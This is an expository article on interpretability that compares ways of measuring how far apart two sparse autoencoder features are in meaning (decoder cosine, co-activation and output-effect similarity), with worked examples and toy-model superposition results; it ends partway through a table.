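# Measuring how far apart two neural features are in meaning

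## Features, and what it means for two of them to differ in meaning

A feature is a learned component of a neural network's internal activity that is active on some inputs and not on others. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs, break that activity into thousands of features and often want to know how different two of them are in meaning. For example, one feature in a language model might be active on mentions of the Byzantine Empire and another on symptoms of meningitis, and most people would say that these two are far apart in meaning. Researchers can't measure this difference directly, so they compute something else, such as the angle between two features or how often they are active together, and treat the result as a distance between meanings. Whether this is justified depends on what a feature is and on which sense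 of "difference in meaning" they have in mind.

### Hidden states and superposition

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer and token position, the model computes a list of numbers called the hidden state. This list is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

Taking a hidden state apart one number, or neuron, at a time works badly because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small one-layer language model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

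One likely cause is superposition. The hypothesis is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a weighted combination of many neurons. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Features on nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other slightly, and the interference is tolerable as long as only a few features are active at once. This sparsity may also make it possible to recover the features, since without it the problem would have too many unknowns for the available measurements.

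Neurons can also mix topics without any superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with a small calculation. Suppose that a model has a single on-off neuron and that its data contain four equally common, mutually exclusive features, A to D, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts that case perfectly and splits its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. A and B can be unrelated, so a shared neuron is poor evidence that two topics are close in meaning.

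### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the hidden states of a finished model. It rebuilds each hidden state as a sum of a few features chosen from a large dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion samples from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

The first half of the SAE, the encoder, determines when a feature is active. For a hidden state $x$, the activation of feature $i$ is

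$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_i \cdot (x - b_d) + b_i\big)$$

Here $w_i$ holds the encoder's weights for that feature, $b_d$ is a fixed offset that the SAE subtracts from every hidden state, and $b_i$ is a number that sets the threshold. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so the feature's activation is positive if the hidden state points far enough along $w_i$ and zero otherwise.

The second half, the decoder, fixes what an active feature adds:

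$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each feature $i$ has a decoder direction $d_i$, a vector of length one. If only two features are active at some position, with activations 3 and 1.5, the rebuilt hidden state $\hat{x}$ is the offset plus 3 times the first feature's direction plus 1.5 times the second's.

Training adjusts the weights to bring $\hat{x}$ close to $x$, while a penalty on the sum of the activations pushes most of them to zero. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes a common variant, TopK, which has no penalty and in which the encoder keeps only the K largest activations at each position.

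SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. It doesn't take into account what a feature means or how it affects the model's output. One consequence, explained in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), is that if two true features always occur together in the data, no training objective based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them.

Each feature has encoder weights, which help determine when it is active, and decoder weights, which give its direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that an SAE can learn exactly the right decoder direction for a feature that is hardly ever active, because TopK usually selects another feature instead. Comparing directions alone would count that feature as found.

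### Why researchers want distances between features

The simplest use of such a measure is to find duplicate features in a large dictionary. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) recommends the decoder cosine for this, the cosine of the angle between two decoder directions, and claims that it "directly measures semantic redundancy". The paper argues that similarity between encoder weights, by contrast, may reflect only the pressure towards sparsity. This is a reason to distrust encoder weights, but showing that the decoder cosine tracks meaning requires separate evidence.

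Researchers also use distances to match features across training runs. Two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts list their features in different orders and do not learn exactly the same features. Matching is harder still between dictionaries of different sizes because of feature splitting, in which several narrow features in the larger dictionary replace one broad feature in the smaller. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, point out that one can match features by direction, activation pattern, effect on the output or written description, and that these methods can give different matches.

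Researchers who follow a feature from one layer to the next often use the decoder cosine too, since it can be computed from the SAE's weights without text or experiments. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that the cosine doesn't test whether the two features are active on the same tokens, or whether the earlier one changes the later one. Two early features may each have a low cosine with a later feature and still activate it together, when their sum moves the hidden state into the region where the later feature is active.

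A last use is simplifying circuits, which are graphs whose nodes are features and whose edges show how one feature influences another. These graphs quickly become too large to read, so researchers merge nodes that seem to play the same role. Whether two features play the same role depends on the behavior being explained. In a circuit that answers "which day comes after Monday?", merging the features for Monday and Tuesday would erase the step that needs explaining, but in a circuit that sorts emails by subject, it might be harmless. Pruning duplicates, by contrast, is only for pairs in which one feature can replace the other.

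### Similarity and relatedness

Monday and Tuesday are similar because both are days of the week. A judge and a court are closely related but not similar, since one is a person and the other an institution. *SimLex-999* (Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, 2014) makes the same distinction, describing a car as similar to a bike but only associated with petrol. The two relations overlap, since cars and bikes are also associated to some degree, but one often holds without the other, so we can't tell from a single number for "closeness in meaning" which relation it reflects.

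Linguistics makes a similar distinction between paradigmatic and syntagmatic relations, which Sahlgren (2008), in *The distributional hypothesis*, traces to Ferdinand de Saussure. Words have a paradigmatic relation when one can replace the other, as "thirsty" can replace "hungry" in "the wolf is hungry". They have a syntagmatic relation when they occur together, as "wolf" and "hungry" do in that sentence. Sahlgren claims that counting which words occur together captures syntagmatic relations, while counting which words appear near the same other words captures paradigmatic ones.

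His example is the word "knife" in ten million words of school-level English. Counting which words occurred together within sections of about 150 words put "knife" near "cut" and "blade", and also near "Noni" and "Nimuk", a boy and his dog in a story where a knife plays a key role. Comparing the two words on either side put it near "hammer", "shovel" and "pencil". Both methods put it near "spoon".

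How often two features are active together may be a poor measure of how close they are in meaning. Monday and Tuesday are alternatives for the same slot in a sentence, so features for the two words may seldom be active at the same position, however close they are in meaning. High co-activation might only reflect that the features represent things in the same story, such as a boy, a dog and a knife.

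The link between type of count and type of relation is looser than Sahlgren suggests. *Contrasting Syntagmatic and Paradigmatic Relations* (Lapesa, Evert and Schulte im Walde, 2014) tested 537,600 versions of models that compare words by their neighbours. Each model had to pick which of two words was related to a target word. The best versions reached 99.0% accuracy on synonyms and 98.4% on syntagmatic pairs such as *trial* and *judge*. These are the top scores from a very large search, but average accuracy was also above 80% on both. The amount of surrounding text a model counted strongly influenced which relation it captured. Likewise, whether a formula for comparing features responds to similarity or to relatedness may depend on how much text goes into it.

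Testing whether a measure tracks similarity or relatedness requires human ratings that separate the two. Hill and colleagues built SimLex-999 to provide them. They asked 500 native English speakers to rate 999 word pairs for similarity, with instructions explaining that pairs like car and tyre are related but not similar. The older WordSim-353 dataset had vaguer instructions, and the Computer Laboratory at Cambridge illustrates the effect with two pairs. Coast and shore score 9.00 in SimLex-999 and 9.10 in WordSim-353, while clothes and closet score 1.96 and 8.00. When Hill and colleagues had 100 new people rate the WordSim-353 pairs under the SimLex instructions, the mean rating dropped from 5.91 to 4.07, so ordinary speakers can evidently make the distinction once someone explains it.

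Computer models of word meaning were slower to distinguish similarity from relatedness. The ones that Hill and colleagues tested in 2014 reached correlations of only 0.098 to 0.414 with the SimLex ratings, against an average agreement of 0.67 between pairs of raters. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports 0.705 to 0.771 for vectors taken from a large language model. The 0.67 compares one person with another, while the newer figures compare a model with the average of dozens of people, which is a steadier target, so they don't show that the model judges similarity better than people do. They do show that the vectors inside a language model can represent similarity as distinct from relatedness, but not whether distances between single features can.

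The two pairs of terms don't match for opposites. SimLex raters gave smart and dumb a similarity of 0.60 out of 10, and *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (2026), which has a language model score word pairs for similarity and relatedness, uses hot and cold as an example of low similarity (0.10, compared with 0.85 for hot and warm). For linguists, though, hot and cold are a standard example of a paradigmatic pair, and Lapesa and colleagues group such pairs with synonyms. In *Measuring semantic similarity by Word INterchangeability*, Kliegr and Zamazal (2018) had the WordSim-353 pairs rated again by whether one word could replace the other, and they titled their accompanying paper *Antonyms are similar*. A measure that places the features for "hot" and "cold" close together therefore agrees with the linguists' classification but not with the SimLex standard.

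### Content and context

The corresponding contrast for features is between content and context. A feature's activating passages are the stretches of text, or the images, on which it is most active. Here, a feature's content is what those passages are about, and its context is where it is active and which other features are active there. Features for Monday and Tuesday have similar content, while features for judges and courts differ in content but share much of their context.

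A passage that activates the feature for judges will probably also mention a court. Anyone who compares whole passages, and not just the words on which each feature fires, can therefore easily mistake features that occur in the same contexts for features that are similar in meaning.

Interpretability research has no settled terms for features and their meanings. Suvorikova and colleagues use "context" for a whole distribution of inputs, such as documents on one topic, "feature" for a property that a learned component may capture, and "latent" for the component itself. Philosophers of mind use "content" for the thing in the world that an internal state represents, and "vehicle" for the state itself. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* uses this distinction to clarify the word "feature", which interpretability papers apply both to dog snouts and to the parts of a network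 that detect them. It is also an open question whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, and Bricken and colleagues take no position on it.

A feature also need not correspond to any word or concept. Peng and colleagues call a feature interpretable only if its values track the presence or absence of a single concept. Their examples include "Byzantine Empire", "Two-digit numbers in the 10-20 range" and "Something that ends in 'it'", and it is hard to say what the distance in meaning between the first and the last would be. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) examines features that respond to the opening letters of words, for one- and two-letter beginnings that start with "a". The median decoder cosine between them was 0.14 in a dictionary of 32,768 features and 0.01 in one of 131,072. These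 cosines are well defined, but the features differ in spelling, which a thesaurus does not cover.

Word ratings have gaps of the same kind. Hill and colleagues left out pairs that mix parts of speech, such as white and rabbit, because they thought raters would find the similarity very hard to quantify. They also left out every pair with a capital letter, so SimLex-999 has no rating for Monday and Tuesday. Unlike a decoder cosine, which exists for any two features in a dictionary, a distance in natural language exists only for pairs that people can describe and compare.

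## Three formulas for comparing features, and what can be proved about them

Suvorikova and colleagues give formulas for comparing features by direction, by activation pattern and by effect on the output. The formulas have the same form, but a few lines of algebra show that two features can be identical by one formula and completely unrelated by another.

Suppose a text has six tokens, hidden states have three coordinates, and an SAE has learned the four features below. The table gives hypothetical values for each feature's decoder direction and its activation at each token.

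| Feature | Token 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) |
| Tuesday | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| Court proceedings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (0, 0, 1) |
| Legal register | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | (0, 1, 0) |

### The three formulas

The decoder cosine compares directions. Every decoder direction has length one, so the cosine of the angle between two of them is just their dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates:

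$$s_{\text{dec}}(j,k) = d_j \cdot d_k$$

The dot product for Monday and Tuesday is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.6. For the two legal features it is 0, because their directions are at right angles. Every direction can be scaled to length one without losing information, because halving a direction's length and doubling the feature's activations leaves its contribution to the hidden state unchanged.

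Co-activation similarity compares where two features are active, and how strongly. Let $h_j$ stand for the activation of feature $j$ (the $f_j(x)$ of the encoder formula), and let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for the average over all token positions in a chosen set of texts. Let $m_j$ be the square root of the average of $h_j^2$, which measures how strong the feature is overall. The formula is

$$\rho(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h_j h_k]}{m_j\, m_k}$$

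Monday and Tuesday are never active at the same token, so every product $h_j h_k$ is zero, and the similarity is zero too. For the legal pair, the products are 2 at token 4 and 1 at token 5, which average 3/6 over the text. The squared activations average 2/6 and 5/6, so the similarity is 3/√10, or about 0.95. It would be 1 if the two activations were always in the same proportion. Since activations are never negative, the similarity lies between 0 and 1.

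Unlike an ordinary correlation, this formula doesn't subtract each feature's average activation, so chance overlap raises the score. Suppose two unrelated features are each active at half of all positions, independently and always with strength 1. They coincide at a quarter of the positions, so their similarity is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. If each is active at one position in a hundred, their similarity is 0.01. A feature also scores 0.5 against another if it is active at a quarter of the positions where the other is active and nowhere else, with equal strength. A similarity of 0.5 can therefore mean that one feature is a special case of the other, or only that both are very common.

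Output-effect similarity, which Suvorikova and colleagues call causal similarity, compares what happens when one removes each feature. Let $F$ be the function that turns the hidden state $x$ into the output, for example into logits, the scores that a language model gives to every possible next token. Removing feature $j$ subtracts its contribution $h_j d_j$ from the hidden state, which changes the output by

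$$e_j(x) = F(x - h_j d_j) - F(x)$$

This change is a list with one number for each output score. The similarity between two features is

$$s_{\text{eff}}(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[e_j \cdot e_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|e_j\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\|e_k\|^2}}$$

It is close to 1 if both removals change the output in nearly the same way at the same positions, and close to −1 if they change it in opposite ways. The result also depends on what $F$ returns. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the model's probabilities, so such a change counts as an effect if $F$ returns logits but not if it returns probabilities.

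Removing a feature where it is inactive does not change the output. At every token in the example, either Monday or Tuesday is inactive, so $e_j \cdot e_k$ is always zero and the two features' output-effect similarity is 0 for any function $F$. This is true even if removing Monday at token 1 and removing Tuesday at token 2 change the output in exactly the same way.

### Three cosines in three spaces

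Each formula computes the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and only the vectors differ. The decoder cosine uses the decoder directions, which have three coordinates each in the example. Co-activation similarity uses the rows of activations in the table, with one coordinate for each token, so Monday's vector is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0). For output effects, each vector lists the changes at all the tokens, with one coordinate for every combination of token and output score. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the formulas are still cosines when the averages cover an unlimited range of inputs, as long as each feature is sometimes active and removing it has some effect. Otherwise the vector would have length zero and no direction.

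To turn a cosine into a distance, one scales both vectors to length one and measures the gap between their tips. For two such vectors $u$ and $v$ with cosine $s$,

$$\|u - v\|^2 = \|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2 - 2\,u \cdot v = 2 - 2s$$

The squared distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 2 for vectors at right angles and 4 for opposite ones. Its square root is a proper distance in that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. The simpler quantity 1 − $s$ lacks this property. For three directions in a plane at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, 1 − $s$ is 0.5 for each neighbouring pair but 1.5 for the outer two, so the detour through the middle direction totals only 1.

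The three distances use the same formula, but they aren't on the same scale. The squared co-activation distance ranges from 0 to 2, because co-activation similarity is never negative, while the other two squared distances range from 0 to 4. Two features can also have a distance of zero without being interchangeable, because scaling the vectors to length one discards their size. For example, if removing one feature always has exactly half the effect of removing another, the output-effect distance between them is zero.

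### Why direction and activity can come apart

Suvorikova and colleagues use two constructions to prove that the decoder cosine and co-activation similarity do not constrain each other, even if the SAE reconstructs every hidden state perfectly.

For the first, suppose that every hidden state is a positive multiple $z$ of a single direction $g$, and that $z is sometimes above 2 and sometimes not. Suppose also that the SAE has two features with decoder direction $g$, one active when $z$ is at most 2 and the other when $z$ is larger, each with strength $z$. Exactly one feature is active at each position, and it adds $zg$, the entire hidden state, so the reconstruction is perfect. The decoder cosine is 1 and the co-activation similarity is 0.

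The reverse can also happen, with a decoder cosine of 0 and a co-activation similarity of 1. Suppose that every hidden state is $z(g_1 + g_2)$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are at right angles. If one feature has direction $g_1$, the other has direction $g_2$, and both have activation $z$ everywhere, their contributions again add up to the hidden state.

The first construction looks artificial, because a standard ReLU encoder could not carry it out. Along a single direction, the activation that such an encoder computes can't follow $z$ up to 2 and then drop to zero. But a small change to the example gets around this. Suppose that the hidden state has a second component $c$, at right angles to $g$, which is 1 in legal documents and 0 elsewhere, and that $z$ is always below some number $B$. An encoder can then compute

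$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z - Bc), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z + Bc - B)$$

The first feature is active with strength $z$ outside legal documents and the second with strength $z$ inside them, while a third feature reconstructs $c$. The first two share the direction $g$ and are never active together. A penalty on the sum of the activations doesn't discourage this arrangement, since a single feature along $g$ would give the same sum.

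Such a penalty does discourage the reverse construction. Two features that each have activation $z$ together add $2z$ to the penalty, whereas one feature along the diagonal between $g_1$ and $g_2$ reconstructs the same hidden states with an activation of only $\sqrt{2}\,z$, about 1.41$z$. Training therefore favours merging features that always occur together in fixed proportion. A single feature can't replace a pair whose proportions vary from token to token, as they do for the two legal features.

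The first kind of mismatch is also easy to produce in trained SAEs. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) copied SAEs trained on two image models and reassigned the encoder weights among each copy's features, leaving the decoder directions in place. Each feature in the copy had a decoder cosine of 1 with its original but took its activations from a different feature. Li counted the effects of removing a feature and removing its copy as matching if the squared difference between their effects on the output was at most a quarter of the squared size of the original effect. None of the 640 pairs met this standard. Training is not expected to scramble an SAE in this way, but the test confirms that a decoder cosine of 1 does not by itself guarantee that two features have similar effects.

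### Effects on an output that responds linearly

There is a simple link between output effects and the other measures if the output responds linearly to changes in the hidden state. In that case, one fixed matrix $J$ converts any change in the hidden state into the resulting change in the output. Removing feature $j$ changes the output by $-h_j J d_j$. The activation $h_j$ varies from token to token, but $J d_j$ does not, so one can take it out of the average:

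$$\mathbb{E}[e_j \cdot e_k] = \mathbb{E}[h_j h_k]\;(J d_j \cdot J d_k)$$

The two averages in the denominator separate in the same way. Collecting the activations in one factor and the directions in the other gives the main result of Suvorikova and colleagues on output effects:

$$s_{\text{eff}}(j,k) = \rho(j,k) \times \cos(J d_j,\, J d_k)$$

Output-effect similarity is co-activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between the two features' directions after $J$ has transformed them. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so output-effect similarity can't exceed co-activation similarity in magnitude. Two features that are rarely active together therefore can't score highly on it, however close their directions are.

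Suppose the output has two scores, the first equal to the first coordinate of the hidden state and the second equal to the sum of the other two. Then $J$ turns both legal directions into (0, 1), so they have the same effect on the output. Their transformed cosine is 1, and their output-effect similarity is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. The definition gives the same answer. Removing "court proceedings" lowers the second score by 1 at tokens 4 and 5, removing "legal register" lowers it by 2 and 1 at those tokens, and the cosine between (1, 1) and (2, 1) is 0.95. For the weekdays, $J$ produces (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), whose cosine is still 0.6. But their co-activation similarity is 0, so their output-effect similarity is 0 × 0.6 = 0.

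The ordinary decoder cosine does not appear in the equation. The legal pair shows that directions at right angles can have identical effects. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that nearly parallel directions can also have opposite effects. Their two directions share a large component $u$ and differ only in a small component, which is $+0.1v$ in one and $-0.1v$ in the other. The decoder cosine is 0.98, but if $u$ has no effect on the output, the small components push the output in opposite directions and the transformed cosine is −1. If $J$ keeps $u$ and $v$ at right angles, the transformed cosine is negative whenever $u$ affects the output less than a tenth as strongly as $v$ does.

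The decoder cosine also depends on the coordinates in which the network stores its hidden states. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, points out that multiplying the hidden states by an invertible matrix, and the weights that read them by its inverse, leaves the function the network computes unchanged but usually changes the angles between hidden states. When Cain did this to a small network trained on images of digits, its predictions stayed the same but the cosine between two hidden states changed by 0.13 on average. The sets of ten nearest neighbours before and after overlapped by 0.72 on average, where 1 would mean no change.

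Cain compared whole hidden states, but decoder directions transform in the same way. The transformed cosine does not have this problem, because the inverse matrix in $J$ cancels the matrix's effect on $d_j$. *Concept frustration* (2026) proposes a related solution for comparing a network's learned features with human-defined concepts. It replaces the ordinary dot product with one that gives more weight to directions to which the model's prediction is sensitive.

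One can also apply the equation to the hidden state itself. If $F$ returns the hidden state unchanged, $J$ does nothing, and the similarity between what two features add is the decoder cosine times co-activation similarity. Li combines this product with the ratio $r$ of the two features' overall strengths. The squared difference between their contributions, relative to the size of the first feature's, is

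$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,s_{\text{dec}}\,\rho$$

This is small only if $r$, $s_{\text{dec}}$ and $\rho$ are all close to 1, so it also reflects differences in size that a cosine leaves out. For the weekdays it is 2. For the legal pair it is 3.5 or 1.4, depending on which feature comes first, so it isn't a distance in the usual sense. Either way, the two legal features make very different contributions to the hidden state even though removing them has nearly the same effect on the output.

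### What changes when the response is nonlinear

Language models are nonlinear, so the matrix $J$ differs from one hidden state to another. Output-effect similarity can exceed co-activation similarity when the output is much more sensitive at some tokens than at others. Suppose two features are both active at one token and each is also active alone at one other token, always with strength 1. Their co-activation similarity is 0.5. If both push the output in the same direction, and the output is ten times as sensitive at the shared token as at the other two, their output-effect similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99. Suvorikova and colleagues show that a weighted form of co-activation still sets an upper limit on output-effect similarity, as long as the removals are small. The weights are larger at positions where the output is more sensitive to the two features.

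Removing a feature often isn't a small change, though. The matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to small changes in the current hidden state, while removal takes the feature's activation all the way to zero. Suvorikova and colleagues give the example of a one-dimensional output $F(z) = z + Kz^3$ at $z = 0$, with a feature whose removal takes $z$ to −1. The slope at $z = 0$ is 1, so the linear estimate of the effect is −1, but the true effect is −1 − $K$. With $K = -2$, the true effect is 1, so the estimate has the wrong sign. The curvature at $z = 0$ is zero, so checking that point alone would not reveal the error. Their general bound on the error therefore requires a limit on the curvature along the whole path from full activation to none. The bound loosens as activations grow stronger and shrinks towards zero as the fraction of each feature removed gets smaller.

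Zhang and Wang (2026) report in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that the error of a linear estimate depends mostly on the network outside the component being studied. They examined attribution patching, a standard method that uses gradients to estimate how replacing the activation of a component, such as an attention head, would change the output. The curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times that of the component on its own, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). So one can't tell from a component alone whether the linear estimate will be accurate. Zhang and Wang did not test SAE features, but they note that an SAE's encoder would add another source of curvature.

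There are a few direct measurements for SAE features. Li found one pair in an image model that made similar contributions to the hidden state but repeatedly failed the test for similar effects on the output. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, predicted how removing one feature from a small language model would change the features one layer later. The median error was 12% of the true change, even after correcting for features that switched on or off. A full measure of output effects would have to follow the change through all the remaining layers as well.

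The zero for Monday and Tuesday survives all of this. It follows from the definition, without any assumption of linearity.

### Opposite rankings of the same pairs

The example gives these similarities, with the squared distance 2 − 2$s$ in brackets:

| Pair | Decoder cosine | Co-activation similarity | Output-effect similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday and Tuesday | 0.6 (0.8) | 0 (2) | 0 (2) |
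| Court proceedings and legal register | 0 (2) | 0.95 (0.10) | 0.95 (0.10) |

The weekdays are the closer pair by decoder cosine, and the legal features are the closer pair by the other two measures. Both rankings are correct, and they would differ even with a perfect SAE and unlimited text, because the measures measure different things. The directions in this example are hypothetical, and Monday and Tuesday could just as well have been at right angles, so the example can't show that decoder cosine captures similarity and co-activation captures relatedness.

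A statement about the distance between two features must therefore name the measure and, for co-activation and output effects, the inputs as well. Suppose we add two tokens from a contract to the example, and "legal register" is active on each with strength 2 while "court proceedings" is inactive. The co-activation similarity of the legal pair drops from 0.95 to 0.59, and so does their output-effect similarity. The model and the SAE have not changed, and the pair's decoder cosine is still 0.

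Similarity also depends on the unit of comparison. Suvorikova and colleagues compare activations position by position, but one could instead total each feature's activations over longer stretches of text. If we split the example into tokens 1 to 3 and tokens 4 to 6, Monday's totals are 2 and 0 and Tuesday's are 1 and 1. The same formula then gives the two weekdays a co-activation similarity of 0.71 instead of 0. As with Sahlgren's "knife", a wider window raises the similarity of things that occur in the same passage but never in the same place.

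## Whether training should place related features close together: theory and toy models

The formulas don't require features with similar directions to be active together, but training could still produce this pattern. In a network with more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap, and which ones overlap affects how well the network performs. If overlap does less harm between related features, training should place them close together. Researchers have tested this in small networks whose true features they chose.

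### Interference in a toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of numbers and then restore it. Each number $x_i$ stands for one feature, which is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has a direction $W_i$ for each feature. It adds up the directions of the active features to form the hidden state $h$, and then reads each feature back along the same direction:

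$$h = \sum_i x_i W_i, \qquad x'_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

Training reduces the squared difference between $x'_i$ and $x_i$. Substituting $h$ into the second formula shows where errors come from:

$$x'_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|W_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j)\, x_j + b_i\Big)$$

The sum over $j$ is the interference, which is what the other active features add to the reading for feature $i$. It depends on the angles between the directions.

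Suppose two features have directions of length one with cosine $c$, and the offset $b_i$ is left out. If only one feature is active, with strength 1, the reading for the other is ReLU($c$). This is an error if $c$ is positive, but if $c$ is negative, the reading is zero, which is correct. If both are active with strength 1, both readings are 1 + $c$, which is correct for directions at right angles but zero for opposite directions. Giving two features opposite directions therefore causes no error if they never occur together, but a large error when they do.

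### Features that occur together and features that exclude each other

Elhage and colleagues then trained networks on sets of features that are always active together, but with independent strengths, and on sets in which only one feature can be active at a time. Features that occur together were placed at right angles when there was room. With less room they were placed side by side, and with still less they merged into a single direction that represented their sum and lost the difference between them. Features that exclude each other tended to overlap, especially by pointing in opposite directions.

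One network had to fit two sets of three co-occurring features into three dimensions. It often arranged the six directions as the corners of an octahedron, with each feature opposite a member of the other set and at right angles to the other two in its own set. In another experiment, three pairs of co-occurring features had to fit into two dimensions. When the features were rarely active, they formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. When they were active more often, each pair collapsed into one direction.

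In this toy model, features for alternatives such as Monday and Tuesday tend to point away from each other, however similar their meanings. These results therefore don't support a simple rule that related features lie close together.

The arrangement also depends on how the network is built. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a quadratic training objective can produce one large block of overlapping features instead of the several small shapes that form in the ReLU model. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

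The shape that features form doesn't determine which of them become neighbours. If five identical, independent features form a pentagon, any order around it works equally well. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tested how much correlations in the inputs determine the arrangement. It trained small models with 6, 30 or 90 classes in a third as many dimensions, ten times for each setting, and compared the cosines between all pairs of class directions across runs. The average correlation between runs was 0.17 to 0.18 when the inputs were uncorrelated, 0.25 to 0.47 when they were correlated in pairs, and 0.80 to 0.92 when correlations linked all of them. So when the inputs are uncorrelated, which features lie close together is mostly due to chance in the training run.

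### Correlations taken from real text

The artificial data of Elhage and colleagues had simple correlations, while words in real text have many overlapping ones. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each of the 1.6 million training samples records which of 10,000 common words appear in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. Each feature is a word, so the researchers know what each direction stands for. The network receives information only about which words occur together, not about their definitions or order.

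They found that interference can help. Suppose two features are always equal, the hidden state has one dimension, and both features have the direction $1/\sqrt{2}$. If both are active with strength 1, each reading is ½ from the feature itself plus ½ from the other, which is correct. The cosine is 1, and the squared lengths add up to only 1, compared with 2 for two separate directions of length one. If one feature occurs alone, however, both readings are ½ instead of 1 and 0.

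The same calculation works for larger groups. If a few shared patterns account for most of the variation in the data, a network can place features according to those patterns, so that words that usually occur together add to each other's readings. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favours this arrangement because it needs much smaller weights than keeping the features apart. A ReLU can remove the remaining false readings.

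Words that occur together ended up close together in the trained networks. "December" lay near "Christmas", and its presence strengthened the reading for "Christmas". The twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, because January occurs near February and December more often than near August. The network can rely heavily on context. It hardly recovered "Beatles" when that was the only word in the input, but the surrounding words improved the reading in 81% of real samples containing it.

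Prieto and colleagues add a reason for placing features close together, which the earlier experiments had mostly treated as a fallback. They also confirm that closeness depends on how many dimensions the network has. In a test with twelve artificial features whose correlations formed a ring, they kept the data the same and varied the number of dimensions. The ReLU network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, in opposite pairs when it had six to ten, and all at right angles to one another when it had twelve.

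The same thing happened with text. Clusters of related words were distinct with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but reappeared at 800 when the researchers added weight decay. As the networks grew wider, the vectors for the months moved closer to right angles with each other, while Roman numerals still formed an ordered pattern. So a right angle between "January" and "February" can mean that the network had room to separate them, even if the two words were strongly related in the text.

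Where closeness does appear, it probably reflects relatedness more than similarity. December and Christmas are different kinds of thing, but they occur in the same passages, as Sahlgren's boy, dog and knife do. Because the data record co-occurrence over 20 lines, SAE features that are active on single tokens may have quite different correlations from the word features in this experiment.

### Closeness without co-occurrence

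Some patterns come from the task instead. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the direction from one city to another among the 1,000 most populous in the US. Each pair appeared only once, so no two cities occurred together more often than any others. Even so, a linear formula recovered the coordinates of cities it had not been fitted on, with an $R^2$ of 0.98, where 1 would be perfect.

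The network used these coordinates. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 93.2% when the researchers kept only the part of the representation that encoded the coordinates, and to 22.4% when they removed that part. Neighbouring cities lie close together in this part of the space because subtracting coordinates solves the task. Their closeness reflects geography and has nothing to do with which cities people mention together.

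A circle of months in a language model could therefore reflect co-occurrence, or a quantity the model uses for calculation, such as position in the year. We can't determine which from the shape alone. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the shape matches the features' co-activation.

### The same network with different angles

There is a more basic objection to reading meaning from angles. As Cain's experiment with digit images showed, angles depend on coordinates that can change without affecting the network's outputs. If an invertible matrix $A$ turns every hidden state $h$ into $Ah$, each weight vector $w$ that reads it only has to become $A^{-\top}w$, where $A^{-\top}$ is the transposed inverse of $A$:

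$$(A^{-\top}w) \cdot (Ah) = w \cdot h$$

The directions for Monday and Tuesday from the earlier example show what such a change does to features. We drop their third coordinate, which is zero for both, and assume that the next layer applies the weights (2, 1) to the hidden state. The table lists three changes of coordinates, each with the weights that undo it.

| Change | Monday | Tuesday | Next layer's weights | Output for each | Cosine |
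|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (2, 1) | 2 and 2 | 0.60 |
| Second coordinate times 10 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 8) | (2, 0.1) | 2 and 2 | 0.07 |
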